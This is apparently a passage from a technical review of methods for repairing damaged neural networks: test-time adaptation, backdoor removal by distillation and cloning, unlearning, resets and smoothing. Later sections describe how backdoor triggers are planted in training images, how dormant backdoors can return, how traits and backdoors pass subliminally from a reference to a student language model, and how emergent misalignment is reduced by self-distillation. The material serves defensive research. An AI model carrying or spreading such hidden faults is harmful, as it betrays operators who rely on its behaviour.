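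Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Distillation for Continual Model Adaptation*, included this baseline in a comparison at the highest corruption severity. It raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 57.4% to 74.0% on CIFAR-10-C and from 28.6% to 46.8% on CIFAR-100-C. On ImageNet-C the average rose only from 25.9% to 27.9%, with large differences between corruptions. Accuracy in fog went from 35.2% to 53.2%, but with Gaussian noise it fell from 18.3% to 10.1%. (Their ResNet-50 starts higher than the one that Press and colleagues tested, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.)

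The batch has to be representative of the stream, because sixty-four photos of dogs have different averages from a mixed batch, even in good weather. The method also has no effect on most vision transformers, because their normalisation layers calculate new statistics for every input.

More complex methods should at least beat this baseline. *Evaluating Continual Test-Time Adaptation for Contextual and Semantic Domain Shifts* (2022) illustrates the differences between methods with ten objects from CORe50, an image dataset. Re-estimating the statistics gave six correct predictions, Tent gave seven, and CoTTA gave eight.

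### A teacher averaged from the student

*Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022) introduced CoTTA, a method for streams whose conditions keep changing. It uses an averaged teacher with two safeguards. For each batch, an unchanged copy of the original network makes a prediction. If its confidence (the probability of its top answer) reaches a threshold, the target is the teacher's prediction. Otherwise, the target is the average of the teacher's predictions over several randomly altered copies of the image. The student trains to match the target, and the teacher's weights then move slightly toward the student's. Finally, the program restores a small random share of the student's weights to their original values.

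Chen and colleagues used 32 altered copies and restored 1% of the weights after each update. At that rate, half of the weights return to their original values at least once within 69 updates. The original network limits how far the student can drift, but it never supplies a training target. If the teacher gives the same wrong answer for most of the altered copies, the average is wrong too.

In their comparison, CoTTA raised a vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.1% to 54.9%. But it lowered accuracy on low-contrast images, the twelfth of the 15 corruptions in the stream, from 50.3% to 34.8%. It also lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on OfficeHome, a collection of images of household and office objects in several visual styles, from 62.3% to 48.5%.

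On CIFAR-10-C, CoTTA hardly changed some networks. With a ResNet-26, its scores matched those from re-estimating statistics to two decimal places on 14 of the 15 corruptions. One cause may be that the student and teacher start as identical networks. They agree on any unaltered image, so the gradient is zero, and a network that is confident on most images gets few corrections. Chen and colleagues found CoTTA sensitive to its settings, so other settings might have given better results.

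Roy, Moulick and colleagues (2026), in *Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, tested whether a single value of α suits a whole stream. They ran an existing averaged-teacher method on ImageNet-C with values from 0.8 to 0.999. High values gave fewer errors at the highest severity, but the choice hardly mattered at the lowest, and the best value differed between corruptions. They therefore set α for each batch from the student's average entropy e:

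α = min(α_min + β·e, 1)

Here β is a scaling factor. The more confident the predictions on a batch, the more the teacher changes. Roy and colleagues found that wrong pseudo-labels tend to have higher entropy than correct ones, which supports the rule on average. However, the feedback loop lowers entropy, so the rule can pass more of the student's weights to the teacher just when the student has become confident in a mistake. As a safeguard, the method resets the teacher to its original weights when the entropy falls below a set limit.

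### Consensus among recurrent controllers

A group of students can supply better targets than one student if some of them are unaffected by the fault. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to robot controllers. Each member of the ensemble is a recurrent network that receives a different random subset of the robot's sensor readings. All members learned beforehand to imitate an expert controller.

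At every step, member n outputs a normal distribution over actions, with a mean μ_n and a variance σ_n² that expresses its uncertainty. The program combines these distributions one at a time by a method called Kalman fusion. If the combined distribution so far has mean μ̄ and variance σ̄², the next member changes the mean as follows:

k_n = σ̄² / (σ̄² + σ_n²)

new μ̄ = μ̄ + k_n·(μ_n − μ̄)

For example, the members so far may agree on an action of 0.2 with a variance of 0.01. A member with a faulty sensor proposes 0.9 with a variance of 0.09. Its k is 0.1, so it moves the combined action only from 0.2 to 0.27.

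Each member then trains to match the mean of the final combined distribution, μ̄_N. The loss is

L = −Σ_n (1 − k̄_n²) · ln p(μ̄_N | μ_n, σ_n²)

where k̄_n compares member n's variance with that of the final distribution in the same way. The more uncertain a member is, the larger its weight in the loss. An approximate gradient rule avoids storing and replaying past steps, so the members can update after every action.

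Lemmel and colleagues tested three sensor faults on simulated robots. They compared each ensemble with the same ensemble without updates.

| Robot and fault | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs), offset of 0.1 in one leg-angle reading | Could not walk | Close to the original reward if members saw 50% or 70% of readings; no recovery if they saw all of them |
| Ant, one leg-angle reading stuck at zero | Reward dropped sharply | Partial recovery |
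| Half-cheetah (two legs), growing noise in two readings | Collapsed | Travelled further before collapsing |

The paper plots the rewards without giving exact values, so the recovery fraction can't be calculated. The first experiment is the most informative because it shows that neither masking nor updating is enough alone. When all readings were visible, every member received the faulty one, so the consensus was as wrong as the individual members.

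If each member of an ensemble receives half of the readings, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five members doesn't receive a given faulty sensor's reading. With three faulty sensors, only about one member in eight avoids them all. Lemmel and colleagues didn't test several faults at once. The method also requires affected members to have high variance, which training on healthy sensors doesn't guarantee.

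### The original model on stored clean images

An original network that fails on shifted images still works on clean ones. DISTA, the method that Alfarra, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptation with Source Based Auxiliary Tasks*, proposed, stores a set of unlabelled clean images on the device. Each update combines two terms:

L = H(f_student(x_t)) + CE(f_original(x_s), f_student(x_s))

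The first term is the student's entropy on shifted images x_t, as in Tent. The second term is the cross-entropy between the original network's predictions and the student's on stored clean images x_s, which has the same gradient as the forward KL divergence. Both terms leave out images on which the predictions are too uncertain.

The clean reference therefore never classifies a shifted image. Training can still reinforce the student's wrong predictions on shifted images, but the second term penalises any weight change that alters the student's behaviour on clean ones.

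Alfarra and colleagues built DISTA on EATA, a method by Niu and colleagues. A ResNet-50 that was reset before each corruption in ImageNet-C had an average error of 51.9% with EATA and 50.4% with DISTA. Distillation accounted for 0.5 points of the gain, and the rest came from filtering the clean images and adjusting other settings. Training on the clean images' correct labels instead of the original network's predictions gave an error of 51.0%.

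The reported gain was 6% when the network adapted to all the corruptions in one continuous stream. Drift has more time to build up in such a stream, so the larger gain fits the idea that clean images limit drift.

The stored set can be small. The error was 51.1% with 500 images, 50.5% with 5,000 and 50.4% with 50,000. These images came from the ImageNet validation set, so the largest set included a clean version of every test image. This overlap can't explain the whole gain, because 500 images (1% of the set) gave more than half of it.

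### An outside model as the reference

CoDiRe, Chen and colleagues' own method, uses a reference whose weights the student's errors can't reach. It is a frozen copy of CLIP with about 304 million parameters, which classifies images by comparing them with the names of the classes. The procedure for each batch is as follows:

1. The student and CLIP process the same 64 images, and the program converts their logits to log-probabilities z.
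2. For each image, it calculates CLIP's weight λ from the two networks' confidence c: λ = exp(c_CLIP) / (exp(c_CLIP) + exp(c_student)).
3. It blends the two predictions: z_blend = λ·z_CLIP + (1 − λ)·z_student. A softmax turns the blend into probabilities, which serve as both the system's answer and the student's target.
4. It estimates how common each class is in the batch by counting the top answers of the student, CLIP and the blend. Optimal transport then adjusts the student's predictions to fit this estimate.
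5. It updates the student with the sum of three losses. One matches the blend and counts for more when the blend is confident, another increases the mutual information between the student's predictions and the adjusted ones, and the last lowers the student's entropy.
6. It compares the direction of this update with the student's overall movement since a saved copy, the anchor. If the cosine between them is below 0.25, it assumes that conditions have changed and resets the last 20% of the layers to their original weights.
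7. Every 20 updates, it replaces the anchor with the current student.

Because confidence lies between 0 and 1, λ ranges from 0.27 to 0.73. The blend is therefore never far from a simple average, which helps explain why Chen and colleagues found averaging a surprisingly strong alternative. Suppose CLIP gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and the student gives them 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. Then λ is 0.55 and the blend is 0.60, 0.32 and 0.08. The blend favors A, which corrects the student if A is right but replaces its correct answer with a wrong one if B is right.

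Weights based on entropy sometimes reduced accuracy severely. CLIP and the student have different typical levels of entropy, so comparing their entropies favours one network regardless of which is right. When the two networks disagreed, confidence also tracked the true error more closely than entropy did.

Optimal transport adjusts the predictions for the whole batch together. If the student labels 30 of the 64 images "dog" but the estimated count is only 10, the method moves probability from "dog" to other classes, mostly on the images where this changes the student's predictions least. It repeatedly rescales the predictions until the totals for each image and each class match their targets. This prevents a common form of collapse in which the student gives every image the same label. But the counts come from the student and CLIP, so the adjustment can also enforce a wrong estimate.

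Chen and colleagues report that CoDiRe reached 60.7% accuracy on ImageNet-C in 48% of the time CoTTA took. CoTTA reached 54.9%, so the improvement was 5.8 points, or 10.55% in relative terms.

| Method | Accuracy | Time (minutes) | Memory (GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 39.1% | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| Tent | 53.4% | 13.4 | 6.6 |
| CoTTA | 54.9% | 36.6 | 18.4 |
| CoDiRe | 60.7% | 17.9 | 8.2 |

CoTTA is slow because it processes many altered copies and keeps three networks in memory. It was also far from CoDiRe's strongest rival. That was SANTA, which uses no outside reference and scored 59.6%, about one point below CoDiRe.

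### Which layers to reset

Chen and colleagues also varied which layers CoDiRe resets when it detects a change. They tried resetting the deepest layers, the shallowest, random ones, those whose weights had changed most, all layers, and none. Resetting the deepest layers gave the best accuracy across a wide range of reset proportions. Most of the other choices did worse than never resetting.

They attribute this to deep layers adapting to the current conditions while shallow layers respond to shapes and edges that all conditions share. That explanation is doubtful for corruptions, which alter edges and textures directly. It may also be that restoring a shallow layer disturbs the later layers that have adapted to its output, while restoring the last layers disturbs little else.

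Resets raised accuracy slightly, from 86.7% to 87.3% on CIFAR-10-C and from 60.4% to 60.7% on ImageNet-C. Accuracy on ImageNet-C varied by 0.9 points across runs without resets.

### When an outside reference helps

CLIP's weights are independent of the student's, but it receives the same images. On ImageNet-C those images are corrupted, and CLIP is less accurate than the unadapted student. It does far better on the changes of visual style in PACS and OfficeHome, because its varied training data cover such changes well. All figures are percentage accuracy.

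| Method | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C | OfficeHome | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, no adaptation | 57.4 | 39.1 | 62.3 | 73.7 |
| Re-estimated statistics | 74.0 | – | 59.4 | 80.3 |
| CLIP alone | 74.4 | 35.9 | 78.7 | 98.2 |
| Student distilled directly from CLIP | 77.5 | 48.3 | 61.0 | 78.3 |
| Average of student and CLIP, no training | 76.9 | 48.0 | 79.9 | 96.3 |
| CoDiRe | 87.3 | 60.7 | 80.4 | 98.3 |

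On OfficeHome and PACS, CoDiRe beat CLIP alone by only 1.7 and 0.1 points. CoDiRe has to run CLIP on every image anyway, so an operator facing this kind of change could use CLIP's answers and skip the repair.

On ImageNet-C, averaging the predictions of two weak networks raised accuracy by 9 points over the better one without any training, because the networks make different mistakes. Some of CoDiRe's advantage over single-network rivals comes from this averaging. A fairer baseline averages Tent's predictions with CLIP's, which scored 56.6% on ImageNet-C and 86.3% on CIFAR-10-C. Compared with this baseline, CoDiRe's more elaborate training added about 4 points on ImageNet-C and about 1 point on CIFAR-10-C.

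The results for direct distillation are harder to explain. Chen and colleagues attribute its poor performance to CLIP's weakness under distribution shift, but the student improved by 9 points on ImageNet-C, where CLIP is weak, and got slightly worse on OfficeHome, where CLIP is strong. A single pass through a small image set may have given the student too few updates to learn from a good reference.

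A weak reference can still limit the repair. On the three types of noise in ImageNet-C, CLIP's accuracy was only 23–24%, and SANTA beat CoDiRe by 1.6 to 2.3 points. But CLIP was even less accurate on frosted-glass blur, where CoDiRe scored highest, so the reference's accuracy alone doesn't predict the result.

Without labels, an operator has to rely on confidence to decide which network to trust. On CIFAR-10-C, both CLIP and the student were almost always right when their confidence exceeded 0.95. Chen and colleagues' theoretical argument for the blend depends on this being true in general, so it would fail for a reference that makes confident mistakes.

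## Planted faults and references that are not clean

An operator who downloads a network with a backdoor usually has no earlier, clean copy of it. Attackers typically plant a backdoor by adding a trigger, such as a small checkerboard in one corner, to some of the training images and labelling those images with a class of their choice. The network still classifies ordinary images correctly, so operators can't detect the backdoor from its accuracy on them. Researchers therefore also measure the attack success rate, which is the share of images with the trigger that the network assigns to the attacker's class.

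The operator doesn't know the trigger either, so the repair data can't include it. Distillation can leave errors uncorrected on inputs the repair data don't cover, but repairing with clean images may still weaken the backdoor because different inputs share units.

### A reference made from the damaged network

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation* (NAD), made a reference from the backdoored network itself. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the network on a few clean, labelled images. It then trains the original network on the same images to give the correct labels and to match the frozen copy's attention maps.

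An attention map here shows how strongly a layer responds at each position in the image. It adds up the squared activations F_i of all the layer's channels:

A = Σ_i F_i²

The training loss compares the two networks' maps after scaling each to a length of 1:

L = cross-entropy + β·Σ_l ‖ A_ref,l / ‖A_ref,l‖ − A_student,l / ‖A_student,l‖ ‖

The sum covers three depths in the network, and β sets the strength of the matching. Squaring gives the most weight to the strongest responses, which in a backdoored network occur at the trigger whenever it is present.

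Li and colleagues tested six attacks on a small image classifier, five with CIFAR-10 and one with photos of traffic signs. Each repair used 5% of the clean training data (2,500 images for CIFAR-10). They compared NAD with fine-tuning alone, fine-pruning (deleting units that respond weakly to clean images, then fine-tuning) and mode connectivity repair, which searches for better weights on a path between two versions of the network.

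| Average over six attacks | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 99.0% | 83.5% |
| Fine-pruning | 67.0% | 80.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 37.4% | 80.6% |
| Mode connectivity repair | 25.6% | 79.8% |
| NAD | 7.2% | 80.8% |

NAD's reference is itself a fine-tuned copy, and the student apparently ended up much cleaner than this reference. Li and colleagues' explanation is that fine-tuning weakens the response to the trigger and strengthens the response to ordinary content. The student trains on the same labels and is also pulled towards the reference's maps, where the trigger response is already weaker, so the two effects add up. A map that sums the channels captures all of a trigger's effect, which may be spread over many channels.

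They also argue that the maps can correct backdoor units that clean images don't activate. The formula allows this only to a limited extent, because each channel's gradient is proportional to its activation. The attention loss therefore gives no direct correction to a unit that is inactive on every clean image. Random changes to the training images may have helped, since shifting an image leaves a black edge that can resemble a simple trigger.

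The reference doesn't have to be accurate. In one test, Li and colleagues trained references from scratch on the 5% of clean data, and these scored only 61–65% on clean images. Distilling from them still reduced the success rate of BadNets, an attack that uses a fixed pattern, from 100% to 3–5%. But the students' clean accuracy was 75–79%, compared with 81% when the reference was a fine-tuned copy.

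NAD training has to stop early. When it continued for 20 passes through the data, the student began to overfit to its partly cleaned reference, and Li and colleagues recommend stopping once validation accuracy levels off, after about five passes. They also chose a different β for each attack, which an operator who doesn't know the attack can't do. In practice, they advise raising β until clean accuracy becomes unacceptable. With clean data equal to 1% of the training set, attacks still succeeded 35.9% of the time on average, while with 20% the rate was close to zero.

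### Backdoors that survive

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) later found, in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, that NAD left a non-negligible attack success rate. Their method, which also matches the relations between a network's attention maps, reduced attack success by up to 94.85% compared with NAD.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *From Toxic to Trustworthy*, repaired a larger classifier, PreActResNet-18, also using 5% clean data. Attacks still succeeded 49.5% of the time on average after NAD, compared with 26.1% after fine-pruning, whereas Li and colleagues had found NAD more effective. Li and colleagues had blamed fine-pruning's poor result on their network's small last layer, so the ranking may depend on the architecture. None of the existing methods that Zhang and colleagues tested, including NAD, was effective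 against ATTEQ-NN, a stronger attack.

Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *MEDIC*, point out that NAD can only be as good as its first fine-tuning step. Results from Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, support this. They tested the Input-Aware attack, which generates a different trigger for each image, and counted a repair as successful if it reduced attack success to 10% or less. Fine-tuning and NAD both failed in every run on two architectures, but both succeeded on VGG-19. If fine-tuning barely weakens a backdoor, the reference still contains it, so distilling from that reference does little to remove it from the student.

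### Cloning into a fresh network

MEDIC starts from random weights instead. The new network has the same structure as the backdoored one, so each unit has a counterpart, and it trains on a small set of clean images to reproduce the old network's activations. The backdoored network therefore serves as the reference, and the method needs a way to avoid copying the backdoor. It does this by matching only the units that are important for each image:

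L = Σ_i w_i(x) · ((f_i(x) − g_i(x)) / σ_i)²

Here f_i(x) is the activation of unit i in the old network, g_i(x) is that of its counterpart in the new network, and σ_i is the usual spread of that unit's values. The weight w_i(x) is √(a·b), where a is large if the unit's activation is far from its average and b is large if the unit strongly affects the classification. A unit with a = 0.4 and b = 0.1 gets a weight of 0.2. If b is 0, the weight is 0 and the unit in the new network doesn't have to match the old one.

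The program calculates these weights separately for each image. Pruning a unit that serves both the backdoor and normal classification would harm accuracy, whereas MEDIC copies only what the unit does on clean images.

Xu and colleagues tested cloning against nine attacks. It reduced attack success to 8.5% on average, lowered clean accuracy by about 2% and usually took 15 minutes. Without the importance weights, attack success was 36%, so starting with a fresh network was not enough by itself. The new network learned part of the backdoor from activations on clean images alone, probably because matching every unit tends to reproduce the old weights. The hardest case for the method is a trigger built from ordinary features of existing classes, because the units that detect it are also important for clean images.

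### Losses that average accuracy hides

A repair can remove a backdoor and break something else. Song and colleagues looked for such damage by comparing each class's accuracy before and after repair:

loss for class c = max(0, accuracy before − accuracy after)

Overall accuracy can hide these losses. With 100 equally common classes, a 30-point drop in one class lowers the average by only 0.3 points, and gains in other classes can offset that entirely.

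They tested six repair methods on three image collections and three main attacks, using ResNet-18, PreActResNet-18 and VGG-19. They ran each method three times with 5% of the training data. Among the saved versions with an attack success rate of 10% or less, they kept the one with the highest overall accuracy, as an operator using the standard measures would. The table shows the results for BadNets on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) deletes units that are unusually sensitive to small changes, I-BAU trains the network against artificial triggers, and D3 moves the weights away from their backdoored values.

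| Repair | Attack success | Change in overall accuracy (points) | Loss in the worst class (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.8% | −0.6 | 13.7 |
| Fine-pruning | 3.7% | −0.6 | 16.0 |
| ANP | 5.7% | −1.9 | 52.0 |
| I-BAU | 0.8% | −4.6 | 29.0 |
| D3 | 2.1% | −7.7 | 29.7 |
| NAD | 0.9% | −9.0 | 30.3 |

ANP's overall loss of accuracy looks acceptable, but its accuracy on one class fell by 52 points. One class can get much worse even when overall accuracy improves. Against the Input-Aware attack on CIFAR-100, D3 reduced attack success to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.7 points, but accuracy on the worst class fell by 25 points.

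Here, simple fine-tuning removed the same backdoor and did far less harm than NAD. On PreActResNet-18, however, NAD lowered overall accuracy by only 0.5 points, so the harm it does also depends on the architecture.

An operator can't predict which classes to check. In 36 of 48 combinations of data, attack and repair, the attacker's target class was not the worst class in any run, although the repair teaches the network to stop choosing that class and the 52-point loss occurred there. Different repairs also harmed different classes. For each pair of repair methods, Song and colleagues divided the number of classes badly affected by both by the number badly affected by either, and the median was 0.22.

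Some of the smaller losses are probably due to chance. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, and the worst of 100 classes will usually show some decline after any retraining. But class averages can also hide damage within a class. If a repaired network misclassifies ten dogs it used to recognise and recognises ten others it used to miss, its accuracy on dogs is unchanged. Comparing its predictions on each image before and after repair would reveal this.

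### Suppressed abilities that return

A low attack success rate doesn't prove that a backdoor is gone. Song and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which backdoors stayed dormant after repair and later came back, in one case after very little further training. Research on unlearning, which tries to remove an unwanted ability from a language model, suggests why this can happen.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, with Korean standing in for a dangerous ability. They trained a second model on the English alone, which made it an ideal clean reference because it had never learned any Korean. They then distilled this second model into two students, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

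Both students matched the reference almost perfectly, even on Korean text. The researchers then trained all three models on Korean for 500 updates. The student that had started from the bilingual weights relearned the language quickly, while the other student learned it about as slowly as the reference. The students' weights therefore differed greatly even though their outputs had been nearly identical. The experiment gave the same result when the unwanted ability was multiplication and division.

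Therefore, although starting from the damaged weights helps an ordinary repair, it is a drawback if those weights contain something the operator wants to remove permanently.

An operator who wants to remove an ability rarely has a reference that never learned it. Lee and colleagues therefore made their reference with existing unlearning methods, which suppress an ability without erasing it. One method trains the model to give every possible next word the same probability on Korean text while keeping its English intact. Distilling the suppressed model into a student with random weights again made relearning much slower, in some cases nearly as slow as for a model that had never seen the unwanted data. The quality of the suppressed model mattered. In arithmetic, the least resistant student came from a reference that had kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction.

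Training from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model only partly before repairing it. Their method, UNDO, changes every weight θ as follows:

θ_damaged = (1 − α)·θ_suppressed + α·β·N

N is random noise of the size normally used to initialize a network, α sets the amount of damage, and β scales the noise. If a weight is 0.5 and its noise value is 0.3, then α = 0.6 and β = 0.1 give a new weight of 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.3 = 0.218. At these settings, most of the damage comes from shrinking the weights, and changing β made little difference to the results.

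The damaged model then trains to match the suppressed one until it regains 95% of its performance on the wanted skills. This restores English because the suppressed model still produces it, but the suppressed model's outputs contain no competent Korean from which the damaged model could relearn that language.

Lee and colleagues measured resistance to relearning with a formula like the recovery fraction. A score of 0 means the model relearns as easily as it would after suppression alone, and 1 means it resists as well as a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data. As α rose from 0.1 to 0.8, both resistance and the number of training steps increased. In the language experiment, resistance rose roughly in proportion to computation, and even α = 0.2 had a noticeable effect. In the arithmetic experiment, the improvement became meaningful only at about α = 0.55. At its strongest setting,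 UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained from scratch while using 60–80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

The results were weaker on a more realistic task, removing knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons from the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B. With α = 0.25, UNDO slowed relearning but lowered general knowledge scores by 4.88% on average, and some other methods achieved a similar balance between the two. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained too briefly, since they used text equal to only 0.015% of the original training data. They also tested removing abilities rather than backdoors, so we don't know how much noise would remove a dormant trigger.

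### Traits inherited from the reference

A reference can also pass on a fault that has nothing to do with the repair data. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they prompted a language model to be obsessed with cats while it continued sequences of numbers. A student trained on these sequences sometimes began to name cats as its favourite animal, even though the sequences contained no mention of cats.

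The mathematics of the single-layer network shows how this can happen. If D is the difference between the student's weights and the reference's, an update on an input x changes the student's weights by −η·D·xxᵀ. The product of this change with −D, the direction towards the reference, is

η·‖D·x‖²

which is never negative. With a small enough step, no input can move the student's weights further from the reference's, and any input on which the two networks disagree moves them closer. In a deep network, the weights that change also serve other inputs, so the student may acquire other traits of the reference as well. Cloud and colleagues' theory makes a similar argument for a student and a reference that began with the same weights and have changed only slightly.

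This applies to most repairs, because the student usually began as a copy of the reference. The effect can be useful and may help explain why Xin and colleagues could restore a quantized model's mathematical ability with programming text alone. But it also means removing suspicious examples from the repair data is not enough to make a faulty reference safe.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the effect lasts beyond a single small update. Their student matched a reference for handwritten digits only on extra outputs that didn't stand for any digit, yet it still acquired a trait of the reference. The updates stayed weakly aligned with that trait throughout training, and this alignment contributed to the transfer. A proposed countermeasure called liminal training weakened the alignment but didn't prevent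 the transfer.

Training a student to match a reference's full probabilities can transfer more than training it on the reference's text. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter reference on a numerical prediction task. The reference then generated 250,000 continuations of short word lists and 10,000 answers to general instructions. A student trained to match the reference's probabilities on this text explained 38% of the variation in the numerical task, compared with 92% for the reference. A student trained only on the text failed to learn the task. The paper also reports that backdoors can transfer subliminally. Distillation on probabilities, the standard form of repair, may therefore carry a higher risk of transferring a reference's faults than fine-tuning on its answers.

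The training method also affects what a student picks up from its reference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on text from a reference with a preference for cats. Training all the weights did not transfer the preference, but training low-rank adapters did, as long as the optimiser adjusted the step size for each weight. Many repairs of language models use this combination because it needs less memory. The experiment used ordinary training on text, so it doesn't show that updating all the weights would be safe when a student is trained to match the reference's probabilities.

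Researchers disagree about whether starting from different weights prevents the transfer. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different initial weights, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that transfer doesn't require the same initial weights, training data, size or architecture. MEDIC's results also count against relying on new random weights, since a network that started with them acquired part of a backdoor when it matched every activation.

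Lee and colleagues' randomly initialized students, by contrast, did not inherit a hidden ability from their references. One possible reason is that those references had stopped displaying the ability, whereas the reference in a subliminal-learning experiment displays its trait while producing the training data. Suppressing a fault in the reference before distillation is therefore a sensible precaution, but the operator must find the fault first.

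### Self-distillation without a clean reference

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. If the original model is unavailable, the damaged model's own answers are one of the few sources of training data left. Two students tested training on such answers, a form of self-distillation, in a 2026 final report for a Stanford University course. The report is coursework based on single runs, so its results are only suggestive.

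Researchers trained a small adapter for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter model, on bad medical advice and merged it into the model at either normal strength or five times that. In each of ten rounds, they had the model answer 1,024 medical prompts, keeping only the most probable next words as it wrote, and then trained a second adapter on those answers. GPT-4o, another language model, judged 400 answers to unrelated questions before and after the ten rounds.

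| Merged model | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Normal strength | 10.2% | 5.8% |
| Normal strength, second adapter amplified 20 times | 10.2% | 0.5% |
| Five times normal strength | 15.2% | 19.0% |

The students' explanation is that discarding improbable words removes harmful answers when they are rare but reinforces them once they are common. They checked this by asking which historical figures to invite to dinner. At normal strength, the names of dictators had 0.23% of the next-word probability, compared with 35.5% for a list of admired figures. At five times that strength, the shares were 1.58% and 12.2%.

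The increase in the third row is about 15 answers out of 400, which could be chance. The reduction to 0.5% is much too large to be chance, but it depended on amplifying the second adapter after training, and an operator would have to find a suitable amplification factor by testing. The students did not compare self-distillation with distillation from the original model.

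## Resets and smoothing

Distillation needs repair data and many updates, while a reset needs only a stored copy of earlier values and smoothing needs only some extra memory or computation. A reset can replace a recurrent network's memory, all of a network's weights, or only the damaged weights, and what it can repair depends on which of these it replaces.

### Clearing a recurrent state

A recurrent network usually starts a sequence with its memory set to zero, and clearing the memory returns it to that state. If the weights and inputs are sound, this removes the damage completely, but it also erases everything the network had stored.

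How far the memory drifts depends on its design. Mamba-2, a recurrent architecture for language models, has two kinds of memory. *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) reports that the main one can grow out of control over a long text because it accumulates a running sum. The other stays much more stable because it depends only on the last four tokens, so older errors can't build up.

*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* describes versions of Mamba that researchers have modified to update the main memory only at selected tokens or to force it to drop earlier context. Like clearing the memory, these changes limit how much of the text the network can use. To avoid this limit, the paper instead recommends training the network on memory values like those that long sequences produce.

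Clearing the memory at intervals equal to the training sequence length, to keep it within a familiar range, can be too late. *Stuffed Mamba* reports that some models' predictions got worse well before the text reached that length. The end of a document or conversation is often a better time, since the old context matters less afterwards.

### Reloading all the weights

Press and colleagues proposed RDumb in 2023 as a deliberately simple baseline for test-time adaptation. They also built a longer image stream, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), because existing streams were too short to show whether an adapting network would eventually collapse. Each run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the usual ImageNet-C stream. Every image has two ImageNet-C corruptions, and over the stream one gradually fades as the other grows.

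The researchers kept the difficulty constant within each run. They measured an unadapted ResNet-50's accuracy on more than 463 million corrupted images, then chose combinations of corruptions on which it scored about 34% (Easy), 17% (Medium) or 2% (Hard). Each level had nine runs, one for each pairing of three speeds of change with three orders of corruptions.

RDumb minimises entropy, as Tent does, but skips images on which the predictions are uncertain or repetitive. It reloads the original weights after every 1,000 updates, or 64,000 images. ETA adapts in the same way but without resets, and EATA adds a penalty for moving away from the original weights. The table shows a ResNet-50's percentage accuracy.

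| Method | ImageNet-C stream | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Re-estimated statistics | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA looked stable on the shorter stream but collapsed to 1.1% on CCC-Medium, where periodic resets raised the score to 38.9%. Reloading the weights alone would only give the unadapted network's scores, shown in the first row. RDumb does better because the network adapts again after each reset. Re-estimating the normalisation statistics is enough to get about half of its gain on CCC-Medium. With ResNet-50's usual 76.1% as the clean score, RDumb's recovery fraction is about 0.36 on Easy, 0.37 on Medium and 0.11 on Hard.

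ETA can be reset often because it adapts quickly. In a test on four other corruptions, its accuracy peaked after about 200 updates and then declined more slowly than it had risen. Accuracy was 46.7% with a reset every 1,000 updates, but fell to 42.1% with one every 125 and only to 46.4% with one every 2,000.

Press and colleagues also compared RDumb with EATA on nine architectures. RDumb was better on seven on CCC-Medium but on only five on CCC-Hard. With a Swin transformer on CCC-Hard, RDumb scored 8.0%, while the same network without adaptation scored 9.3%. Resets limit how long harmful adaptation can build up, but they can't make each new round of adaptation useful.

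### Choosing when to reset

A fixed schedule does not depend on the network's condition. Press and colleagues found that the size of the weights grew sharply only after accuracy had collapsed, so it is a poor warning sign. Methods from 2026 monitor the network's predictions instead.

Mishra looks for sudden changes in the predictions. One version keeps a moving average μ and standard deviation σ of their entropy H, and resets the network when

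|H − μ| / σ > 2.5

If the entropy has averaged 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, a value of 2.9 gives a score of 3 and triggers a reset. On CCC-Medium streams of one million images, resetting this way raised average accuracy to 44.2%, from 41.6% with RDumb. Most of the gain came when conditions changed fastest (43.1% compared with 37.4%), and accuracy improved little when they changed slowest (45.2% compared with 44.7%).

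Mishra claims gains of 3–5 points, but the reported averages support only 2.1 to 2.6 for full resets. Partial resets, which move every weight only part of the way back, averaged 41.7%, about the same as RDumb. A separate test of one setting for partial resets gave 44.3%, so the evidence on them is inconsistent.

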